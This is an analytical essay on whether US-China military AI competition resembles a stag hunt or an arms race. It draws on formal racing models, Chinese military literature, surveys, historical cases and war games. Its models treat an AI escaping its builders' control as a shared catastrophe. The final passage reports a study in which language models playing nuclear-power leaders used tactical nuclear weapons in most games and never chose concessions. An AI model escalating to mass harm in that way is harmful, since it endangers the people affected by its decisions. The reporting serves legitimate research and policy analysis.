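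Diplomats will probably not follow this code literally, with two hawkish statements leading to peace. The model also has equilibria in which each side ignores everything the other says, and another in which talk prevents the race only about half of the time. But it shows that unenforceable words can sometimes matter. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved could therefore help even before anyone can verify it, but only if the two countries are in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side will arm whatever it hears. Talk would not fix Schelling's warning systems either, since sincere governments can still mistake a seagull for a bomber.

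### Models of AI races

The best-known formal model of an AI race is about safety rather than weapons. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as planned and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams may also dislike losing to one another, which the model calls "enmity". At the highest level of enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

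Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose also that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Under the paper's formulas, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

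If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, and it stays at that level if they also learn each other's. A team that doesn't know either team's capability has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is weak or that its rival is close behind.

Baliga and Sjöström seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that more knowledge prevents a race, because they consider knowledge of a rival's intentions, whereas Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of its capabilities. Two governments could have good reason to be open about their intentions and secretive about their progress, although in practice it is hard to prove intentions without revealing something about progress.

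Armstrong and colleagues give their teams no option to stay out, so their model can't show whether fear starts a race. It is more useful for studying Paul Scharre's worry about armies that skip testing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing for safety. Racing makes a state more likely to win but brings a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with the benefit of a safe win, how far ahead the leading state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

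They find four possible situations. In "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race. "Trust" is essentially a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", each state pauses whatever the other does. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the other state races to overtake it.

Their formulas give rough boundaries between racing and pausing. If two states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything and there is little doubt about the technology, both race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the winner gains only 70 percent as much over the loser, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So a state that sees losing control as the end of civilisation would readily pause, while one that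 sees it as an expensive accident would race.

These numbers depend heavily on the 15 percent, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic outcomes in general. If racing carried a 5 percent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost to speed, the first boundary would rise from about 1.6 to 2.9. Their "pause" is also milder than a real moratorium, because one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence, only safely. A real moratorium might leave nobody with it for decades, and the model doesn't cover how governments would judge that outcome.

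Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Pete Hegseth's instruction in January 2026 to worry more about slowness than about imperfect alignment is evidence against their claim. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

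The more serious problem with applying the model to most military AI is that it assumes a shared catastrophe. Both countries would suffer if either lost control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to stop. A drone that misidentifies its target mainly harms the people near it and perhaps the army that launched it. The reasons for pausing work on superintelligence therefore don't apply to drones or targeting software, except where a malfunction could start a war.

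### What the models leave out

Several of these models have governments choose only once, but real governments choose every year and can change their minds after seeing what their rivals do. Repeated choice could make restraint easier, since a state that can survive being cheated for a year can wait to see how its rival behaves. It could also make restraint harder, because weapons accumulate and a small lead may grow into a dangerous one. James Fearon complained that no existing model of arming combined three basic features of the problem: repeated decisions, arms that accumulate, and the ability to attack at any time.

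The option to attack matters because states may arm to prevent a war. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an arms race is simply a waste that leaves both sides worse off. They acknowledge that a deterrence theorist could reply that the weapons make war too damaging to start, and that their model can't settle that argument. Proving that fear can cause an arms race therefore doesn't prove that it can cause a war.

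All of these models also treat a country as a single person with consistent wishes. Baliga and Sjöström note that extremists on both sides may want tension and could stir it up to frighten the other country's leader. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president thinks about the next election as well as the national interest. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, contractors who profit from military AI would have an effect similar to lowering the cost of arming. If such contractors back enough of the possible governments, the aggressive minority may not be small.

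Above all, nobody has measured the payoffs. Analysts can only guess whether arming alone is worth 3 or 5 to Xi Jinping or to an American president, and what range of governments each thinks they might be facing. The best available clues are how each side interprets the other's programmes and how it responds to them.

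## Do American and Chinese military AI programmes respond to each other?

Chinese military writers follow American AI closely, and many cite American progress when they urge China to work faster. American officials cite China too, although less often in their latest AI plans than one might expect. It is harder to tell what each side is reacting to. If each is reacting mainly to the other's speeches and strategies, calmer language could help. If it is the other's weapons, only restraint in building them would help. If it is commercial breakthroughs such as chatbots, neither would make much difference.

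### Zeng's 140 articles

Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* provides the most detailed evidence about Chinese thinking. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title and found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Zeng reviewed every article and used software to count the words.

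Ninety of the articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States, and the articles name it more often than all other countries combined. Russia comes next. The authors discuss American strategies, research projects and operational ideas such as drone swarms, partly to judge the threat and partly to find things worth copying. Most think China is behind the United States, and a few think it also trails Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use.

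The earliest article, from 1988, is about software to help commanders make decisions. In it, Qian Xiaojiang described rapid American progress and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone took up the subject for the next 25 years. Interest began to grow quickly in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced a new strategy and a computer program won at Go.

In late 2014, Chuck Hagel, then the US defence secretary, announced the Third Offset, a strategy to keep the American military lead through AI, autonomy and related technology. Many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States wanted to preserve its advantage over China and Russia. Wang Li, a defence-industry author, wrote that China urgently needed to catch up. He warned of a "huge generation gap" and added that "being backward means being under the control of others".

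AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 shocked China's public and armed forces. The article that other writers in Zeng's sample cited and downloaded most explains how AlphaGo works and what an army could do with similar software. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote the article, warned elsewhere that in AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," because a war might not leave enough time. By contrast, he thought an army could make up for old equipment by buying new, and could build information networks gradually. In stag hunt terms, Hu thought being caught unarmed would be extremely harmful, and a government that agrees with him will arm even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

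Later in 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a national research plan. Many Chinese strategists took these as signs that America was making AI a national priority. In July 2017 China issued its own national AI plan, which gave AI a role in military command, war-gaming and equipment. Zeng cites Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, two American analysts who noticed that the Chinese plan closely resembled the American one in both its aims and its details.

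Li Hao and Du Yanbo wrote in 2022 that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military. They thought their colleagues were exaggerating what AI could do, but almost no one else in Zeng's sample shared their view.

Zeng concludes that talk of a race has made both countries feel insecure and invest more in military AI. The resulting security dilemma could lead to a conflict between two nuclear powers, "becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy". Americans fear losing the race, while the Chinese articles are mostly about narrowing the gap. Zeng also sees an opportunity in China's habit of copying the United States, since China might copy safer American practices too.

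### What the articles can't show

The articles are all public, so they leave out secret plans, and Zeng does not treat them as the Chinese military's official position. People who write about military AI also tend to favour it. An engineer seeking a research grant has much the same reason to invoke a foreign rival as an American contractor seeking a sale.

The United States also publishes a great deal about its military AI, so Chinese authors who rely on open sources would probably cite it more than any other country, whether or not they feared it. And 50 of the 140 articles don't mention the United States at all, which is surprising if fear of America is the main reason for Chinese interest in military AI.

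The timing is suggestive, but interest in AI was growing almost everywhere in 2016, and Zeng does not compare the military articles with Chinese articles on AI in other fields, such as medicine or manufacturing. Zeng's search terms may also exaggerate the rise, because Xi Jinping told the armed forces in 2017 to speed up "intelligentization", which gave anyone writing about military AI a good reason to put "intelligent" in the title. Zeng also notes that some of China's AI initiatives began before 2016.

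The articles show that Chinese experts used American programmes as an argument for Chinese ones, but not that any Chinese programme would have been smaller or slower without that argument. The 2017 national plan is the best candidate for a decision that American documents influenced. But a government may copy a rival's plan because it likes the plan, and without them China might have written a different plan that was just as ambitious.

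### Chinese doubts about being ready

In *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), published by the Georgetown research centre CSET, Ryan Fedasiuk examined 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. He found that these writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of what the Pentagon would buy. He compared this with the mistaken American fears of a "missile gap" during the Cold War.

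The Chinese experts feared that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command networks or leave it too little time to respond to an attack. Fedasiuk traces these fears mainly to an American anti-ship missile that uses AI, software that finds and exploits security flaws, and decision-support and training programs. The experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and investment, but many also thought that AI would make war by miscalculation more likely, whichever country developed it.

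Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. The writers doubt that China can protect its networks from hackers or keep communications working in a major war, and they complain of poor data, weak sensors and inadequate testing. Several worry that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict, which contradicts a common American belief that the Chinese military has few such concerns.

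These doubts could slow China down, but they could also support requests for more money. Bresnick can't say how much influence the authors have. He points out that criticising the armed forces can damage a career in China, so he also counted recommendations as evidence of doubt. If an author said that China should develop better sensors, he assumed the existing ones were not good enough. That is sensible, but it may make the authors look more worried than they are, since nearly every technical article recommends further work.

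These articles express fear, but also hope of getting ahead. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly on the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Bresnick found a similar hope among many of the experts he read. If China expects AI to put it ahead, it has a reason to build it even if the United States holds back, and reassurance from Washington would not help much.

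The three collections of articles also overlap. Zeng, Fedasiuk and Bresnick all read the same fairly small community of writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would normally be.

### From doctrine to purchases

Chinese doctrine gives the armed forces a reason to adopt AI whatever the United States does. In a 2021 article on AI and China's "revolution in military affairs", Kania described how Chinese assessments of future war had moved from "informatized" to "intelligentized" warfare. Under this theory, AI is the next stage of military development, so a modern army will need it. But Chinese officers were studying American methods while the theory developed, and many of them discuss AI in American terms. They expect AI to shorten the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a description of combat decisions by the US Air Force colonel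 John Boyd.

The Chinese military has published no official guidance on how to fight an intelligentized war, according to Bresnick, and it keeps the definition vague on purpose. Its ideas about current warfare are clearer, and involve paralysing an enemy by attacking the networks, sensors and command systems that link its forces, using AI to find the weak points. This would suit a war against the United States, whose forces depend heavily on such systems, although it would also work against other modern armies.

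Purchasing records show what Chinese military units want, which may differ from what their theorists admire. Among the more than 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues collected, many of those for command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting seemed intended to counter American strengths. The military wanted software to pick out submarines from underwater sound. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could be important in a war over Taiwan. It also wanted software to follow ships by combining satellite and radar data, and to calculate the orbits of satellites precisely enough to track and perhaps target them.

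Other requests have little to do with the United States. Chinese units asked for facial recognition at their base gates, portable systems for making deepfakes in Tibet, and software to detect online gambling. They also wanted decision-support tools, which Probasco and colleagues attribute partly to the military's distrust of its own officers' judgement, a reason that would hold even if the United States had no such tools.

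The requests are limited evidence. Probasco and her co-authors saw only public ones and could not tell which led to working systems. They assumed that requests for ocean monitoring had a military purpose because the military issued them, but much of the same data is useful for weather forecasting and safe navigation. They also did not count the requests by purpose, so the share meant to counter the United States is unknown.

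A Reuters review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records found work on automatic target recognition and battlefield decision support that mirrored American efforts. Chinese engineers may have copied the Americans, or both countries may have applied the same technology to the same problems. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed.

Language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which became popular for civilian work, spread through the Chinese military in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the military bought tools based on these models, mostly from private firms. In contrast, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which analyses 2,857 AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing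 military ties still led overall. Private companies may simply have been quicker to adapt a new commercial product for military use.

### How far American plans cite China

American military strategies have linked AI to great-power rivals for years. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named AI among the technologies that would help the country "fight and win the wars of the future". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, cited this alongside Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever led in AI would "rule the world". But Project Maven, which the briefing presented as leading the American military's work on AI, was then being used to identify insurgents in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon's best-known AI programme therefore began as an attempt to solve a practical problem in wars against much weaker enemies,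 and only later became part of the contest with China.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken to senior Biden officials and found them "unusually blunt in private". The journalists concluded that these officials judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning in AI, whatever they said publicly about misinformation or job losses. This evidence is second-hand and concerns AI policy in general rather than weapons.

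The American AI Action Plan hardly mentions China, and the public text of Pete Hegseth's AI strategy never does. Hegseth does refer to "the AI arms race", and one of his projects, a simulation programme called Ender's Foundry, is meant to keep American forces ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". He says the United States already leads those adversaries, but he still wants to hurry. Chinese experts also want their country to hurry, because they think it is behind.

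The Pentagon gives several reasons for its budget requests. Jules Hurst, presenting the 2027 request, justified the record sum for drones by saying they were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to DefenseScoop (2026). In a separate budget document, the Department of the Air Force says it must modernise to "keep pace with the growing military capabilities of China", but this reason applies to everything it buys, not only AI. The Heritage Foundation's *President Trump's FY 2027 Defense Budget Request* (2026) describes the strategy behind the whole budget as defending the homeland and deterring China.

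Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has cited a rival's AI as one reason to update American rules on autonomous weapons. Senator Joni Ernst asked him whether the rules were keeping pace with the department's drone programme. According to The Cipher Brief, he replied that they "absolutely" needed updating, because of "what's possible by the adversary" and partly because of recent lessons. If the Pentagon loosens the rules, his answer will be good evidence that fear of a rival's weapons contributed, though new rules could also be stricter in some respects.

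Counting references to China can overstate or understate its influence on American programmes. An official who wants money from Congress has a reason to mention China even if he would buy the same weapons without it. Hegseth's memo instructed his own staff, who needed less persuading, so its omission of China may better reflect what he thought mattered. But everyone at the Pentagon knows China is the main rival, so he had little need to name it, and a classified annex may do so.

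### Does race talk change public support?

Surveys can test the effect of words more directly than government documents can, although they measure what the public thinks rather than what generals do. In the best-known experiment, published in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told about 2,000 Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else, while three others each read a short news item. In the first item, a national security official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third repeated that warning and added a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

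All four groups then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Only the item quoting Musk had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe estimate that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist item made little difference.

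The experiment can't show whether the phrase "arms race" itself raises support for military AI, because every participant read it, including those in the comparison group. The nationalist item may have had so little effect because participants had just read that both countries were spending billions on weapons and surveillance. Hawking's item described the same danger as Musk's but didn't have the same effect, so part of the difference may have come from the speaker, the wording or chance.

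Most participants did not see investing in military AI and cooperating as alternatives. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.05 between their answers on the two policies, which is close to no relationship. Among people who read Musk's warning, the correlation was −0.12, so even they saw only a slight conflict. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages should explain how investment in military AI could make cooperation less likely.

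Later polls have asked about a rival's actions rather than about a race. In a Brookings survey of 2,000 American internet users in August 2018, 30 percent wanted AI for warfare, and 45 percent did if adversaries were already developing it. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall for Gallup, reports an almost identical change in 2025. Support for American autonomous weapons that use AI rose from 39 to 53 percent if other countries developed them first, and opposition fell from 48 to 32 percent.

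These results suggest that about one American in seven thinks like a player in a stag hunt and would support building the weapons only if other countries did. The true share could be larger, because some of the 39 percent who supported the weapons from the start may have assumed that other countries were already building them. Gallup asked about other nations in general, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) named China in its headline.

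In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was beneficial in general, followed by how hawkish they were. People who thought AI was riskier were also more supportive. Jungherr and his co-authors had expected the opposite, and suggest that some people may see dangerous technology as something their country can't do without. Fully autonomous lethal weapons were the least popular use in every country, so the public might tolerate a faster build-up but still object to machines that kill without human approval.

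A small experiment described in a forum post, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, found that people thought US-China cooperation was more likely after reading a frightening story. Participants read that their country faced a plausible threat and that their advisers unanimously recommended a military strike, which 38 percent of them authorised. They then put the chance of a US-China agreement against using AI to develop biological or chemical weapons at 48 percent, compared with 39 percent among people who had not read the story. The combined result for four such questions was only just statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

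Americans seem to overrate China, much as Chinese experts overrate the United States. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, respondents who said China was more advanced in AI outnumbered those who said the United States was by three to one, although many were unsure. American companies still had the strongest models. The survey covered AI in general rather than military AI, but voters who believe their country is behind are likely to find arguments for catching up persuasive.

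### Words, programmes or civilian breakthroughs

Both militaries clearly respond to civilian breakthroughs. Chinese officers responded to AlphaGo, and Hegseth's strategy requires the American military to respond to each new commercial model. AlphaGo is a slightly ambiguous example, since part of the shock in China came from an American company owning its developer. DeepSeek is a clearer one. Fear of a foreign lead may have made the Chinese military keener to use AI, but it could adopt DeepSeek's models quickly because a Chinese company had already built them.

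There is fairly good evidence that China responds to American military strength, but less evidence that it responds to American AI in particular. The submarines and satellites that Chinese units want to track were a problem for them long before the current interest in AI. If the Pentagon cancelled its AI projects, China would still want better ways to find those submarines. This supports the view that rivalry drives military AI whatever people say about it. The American anti-ship missile that worried Fedasiuk's experts is closer to a case of one side's AI prompting the other's, though he does not trace a particular Chinese weapon to it.

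The strongest evidence that American statements influence Chinese thinking comes from the Third Offset, which Chinese strategists discussed as a plan before they could see most of what it would produce. Wang Li attributed the idea of an "intelligent" arms race to the United States and other military powers. Wang's article suggests that the provocation Rendall and colleagues fear over superintelligence had already happened in military AI by 2017, at least among people who write about it. Fedasiuk also found that some experts relied on inaccurate projections, so they were reacting to what they had read about American forces rather than to the forces themselves.

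American statements therefore probably strengthened the case for military AI inside China and influenced how Chinese planners thought about it, but nobody has shown that they changed how much China built. There is even less evidence of Chinese influence on American programmes. American officials cite China to justify spending and export controls, but there is no study of the American side comparable to Zeng's, and public sources rarely link a particular American AI weapon to a particular Chinese one.

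It also matters whether either country would slow down if the other did. Fedasiuk advised American commanders to weigh the drawbacks of some systems, such as one that could track China's mobile missile launchers without human help, before racing to build them. He thought it was unclear whether China would hold back in return.

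## What past arms races and war games show

An arms race between the United States and China need not end in war. The European powers were racing to enlarge their armies when the First World War began, but the United States and the Soviet Union ran a far larger arms race without fighting each other. In a 1950s study reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), the political scientist Samuel Huntington thought races to build larger forces were more dangerous than races to build better weapons, because larger forces put a growing burden on both countries, while new inventions keep giving both a fresh start. The race in military AI has so far been mostly to build better systems. That may be changing, since *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a 2026 RAND assessment that cheaper autonomous systems could favour the countries able to build the most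 of them.

### German leaders before 1914

In December 1912, during a war in the Balkans, Kaiser Wilhelm II met his senior officers without the chancellor. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told them that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", according to the diary of an admiral present. Over the next eighteen months Germany greatly expanded its army, France lengthened military service from two years to three, and Russia planned to add about 40 percent to its peacetime forces by 1917. In the spring of 1914 Moltke told the foreign minister that Germany could still beat its enemies but might not be able to in two or three years. That July the German government backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might fight. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later conceded that the war had been, in a sense, preventive.

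Moltke's reasoning is probably the best historical support for the idea that expecting a war helps to cause it. He thought he was choosing between a war in 1914 and a worse one in 1917, so fighting early looked prudent. If he had thought peace could last, Russia's growth would have been a reason to worry but not to attack. A general who believes that an AI-enabled war is certain, and that the other side's software is improving faster, could reason the same way.

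But Moltke had wanted a war in 1912 and did not get one. Bethmann Hollweg worked with Britain to stop the Balkan fighting from spreading, and the crisis of 1914 came only after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Austria's decision to crush Serbia. Moltke was also right that Russia was getting stronger. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer argue that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe, in which case the Russian threat was partly an excuse. The most famous arms race of the period, the naval contest with Britain, had largely eased by 1912, when Germany began spending on the army instead.

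### The bomb project

Scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one. German officials decided against a crash programme in 1942, and in late 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a scientist at Los Alamos, left soon afterwards because the original reason for the work no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

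The fear of a German bomb helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union, though it did not fulfil itself in the way Merton described, because Germany never built one. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of secret weapons work. Stalin approved a small programme later that year and a crash programme after Hiroshima.

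A sceptic can reply that the fear of Germany determined who got the bomb first, and when, but not whether anyone did. Scientists had published the discovery of fission by early 1939, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, which did much to persuade Washington. Stalin was unlikely to leave such a weapon to others once he knew it worked. The case also provides little evidence about whether arms races cause wars, because the United States was at war for most of the project.

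### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could deploy 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, and that October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead.

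As the American build-up continued, Khrushchev faced a real missile gap in America's favour, which was one of his reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. During that crisis the US Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* recounts, from the work of Scott Sagan, that a single crew could physically have launched them without authority, because only one control centre was working and there were no coded locks. The United States had a thousand Minutemen by 1967. The Soviet Union also built up its missile force after the crisis, and by about 1970 it had the lead in numbers that Americans had wrongly believed it had in 1957.

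That makes the missile gap the closest of the three cases to Merton's bank run, but the belief in a gap may have mattered less than it seems. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, concluded within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, yet he still approved a very large missile force. The air force and its supporters in Congress wanted a larger one, and domestic politics kept the programme going after the facts had changed. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to build missiles, and had bought few early ones partly because their first model was clumsy and slow to fuel. No war followed, although the Cuban crisis came close.

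### Counting races and wars

Political scientists have tried to count how often arms races end in war, which famous cases can't show. In 1979, Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Paul Scharre uses, studied 99 serious disputes between great powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast the two sides had been arming beforehand and multiplied the two rates, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

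Diehl (1983) tried to replicate Wallace's finding for major powers between 1816 and 1970 in *Arms Races and Escalation* and could not. Critics pointed out that multiplying two countries' rates of arming can give a high score when one arms very fast and the other barely does. Wallace had also counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries, and these made up most of the wars in his data. When Diehl corrected for such problems, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars had no arms race before them.

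Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then ran the test with several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link every time, even after removing the disputed pairs from the world wars. The table gives one of her results.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
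| Wallace | 82% (23 of 28) | 4% (3 of 71) |
| Diehl | 25% | about 12% |
| Sample | 26% (14 of 53) | 8% (17 of 204) |

Diehl's and Sample's figures differ less than their conclusions. In both studies, a dispute was at least twice as likely to become a war if an arms race had come first, but Diehl's data included so few wars that the difference could easily have been due to chance. Sample also found that many of the countries whose arms races seemed to have ended peacefully were at war with each other within five years.

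All three studies started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that deterred a dispute from happening. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) instead identified arms races first, among pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals between 1816 and 1993, and then looked at what followed. The races made both disputes and wars more likely, and there was no sign that they deterred either. This is evidence against expecting a military AI race to keep the peace by itself.

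### Why the link may mislead

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostility caused both.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose there are 260 disputes, 60 between bitter enemies and 200 between states with milder quarrels. A bitter dispute has a 40 percent chance of becoming a war and a mild one has a 5 percent chance, whether or not the two sides have been arming. Half of the bitter disputes follow an arms race, compared with a tenth of the mild ones. Of the 50 disputes that follow an arms race, 13 become wars, or 26 percent. Of the other 210, 21 become wars, or 10 percent. Those figures are very similar to Sample's, although the arms races in this example caused no wars.

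Gibler and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals, and by using a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps. They still found a link between arms races and war. But some rivals are more hostile to each other than others are, and governments buy weapons when they have good reason to expect a fight. Moltke wanted a bigger army partly because he thought war was coming. Researchers can't tell from the numbers whether an army's growth helped cause the war that followed.

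The figures therefore support treating an arms race as a warning sign, which was the more modest of Wallace's conclusions. They don't show that ending a race would prevent a war, and in Sample's data about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. These studies also measured conventional build-ups, mostly from before computers mattered much in war, and their methods might not detect a race to develop military software.

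### How AI could turn a crisis into a war

The most discussed danger is speed. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways existing AI could influence whether a country goes to war. In the first, automated systems start the fighting without a leader having chosen it. Two countries' autonomous submarines or aircraft might react to each other, or a system might respond to a cyberattack by itself. In the second, a leader decides but relies on a system that predicts what the enemy will do. People tend to trust computer output, and Erskine and Miller worry that fluent language models strengthen this tendency, because users credit the models with judgement that Erskine and Miller think they lack.

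Having time to assess warnings of an attack mattered during the Cold War. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, or nearly three a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, and somebody had to assess each one before ruling out an attack. Rendall and colleagues fear that weaker nuclear powers might hand even launch decisions to machines if they thought they were losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was built to help launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead. They also acknowledge that a good AI system might assess a warning more calmly than a frightened general.

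Machines could also make it harder for rivals to read each other's signals. A captain who turns his ship away from a confrontation is signalling restraint, but when an autonomous boat turns away, the other side has to guess whether the move was a signal or just the result of its collision software. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, and so be much too confident. Forged video could show a provocation that never happened or make a real apology look false.

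A third argument, which the Chinese officials also made to Gregory Allen, is that leaders will take more risks when they expect fewer of their own people to die. This is plausible, so unmanned weapons may lead to more incidents, but they may also make it easier for leaders not to retaliate after each one. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have found it much harder to hold back.

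In the last route, which is the closest to 1914, a government attacks because it thinks the balance of power is about to turn against it. The usual fear is an AI that can find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, which would make a disarming nuclear strike possible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views from its contributors on how seriously to take this. James Fearon thinks that no attacker could rely on such a strike, because it could never rehearse one realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. Karl Mueller answers that a leader who thinks a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike could attack out of fear, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

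Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before anyone has AGI, when governments are guessing about each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but governments that think they are racing usually become more secretive, as nuclear physicists did in 1940.

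### Games with people and games with models

No two great powers have fought each other with modern AI, so researchers have simulated it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports on a war game set in a future East Asia. Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, all with many autonomous systems. Some players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces might deter better than unmanned ones, because a country shows its commitment more clearly when it puts its own people at risk.

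More recent war games have used language models as players instead of people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. All three models have since been superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither could see the other's choice until both had moved.

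The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in most of their games: Claude in 86 percent, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly escalated moves that were already extreme. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model ever picked one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

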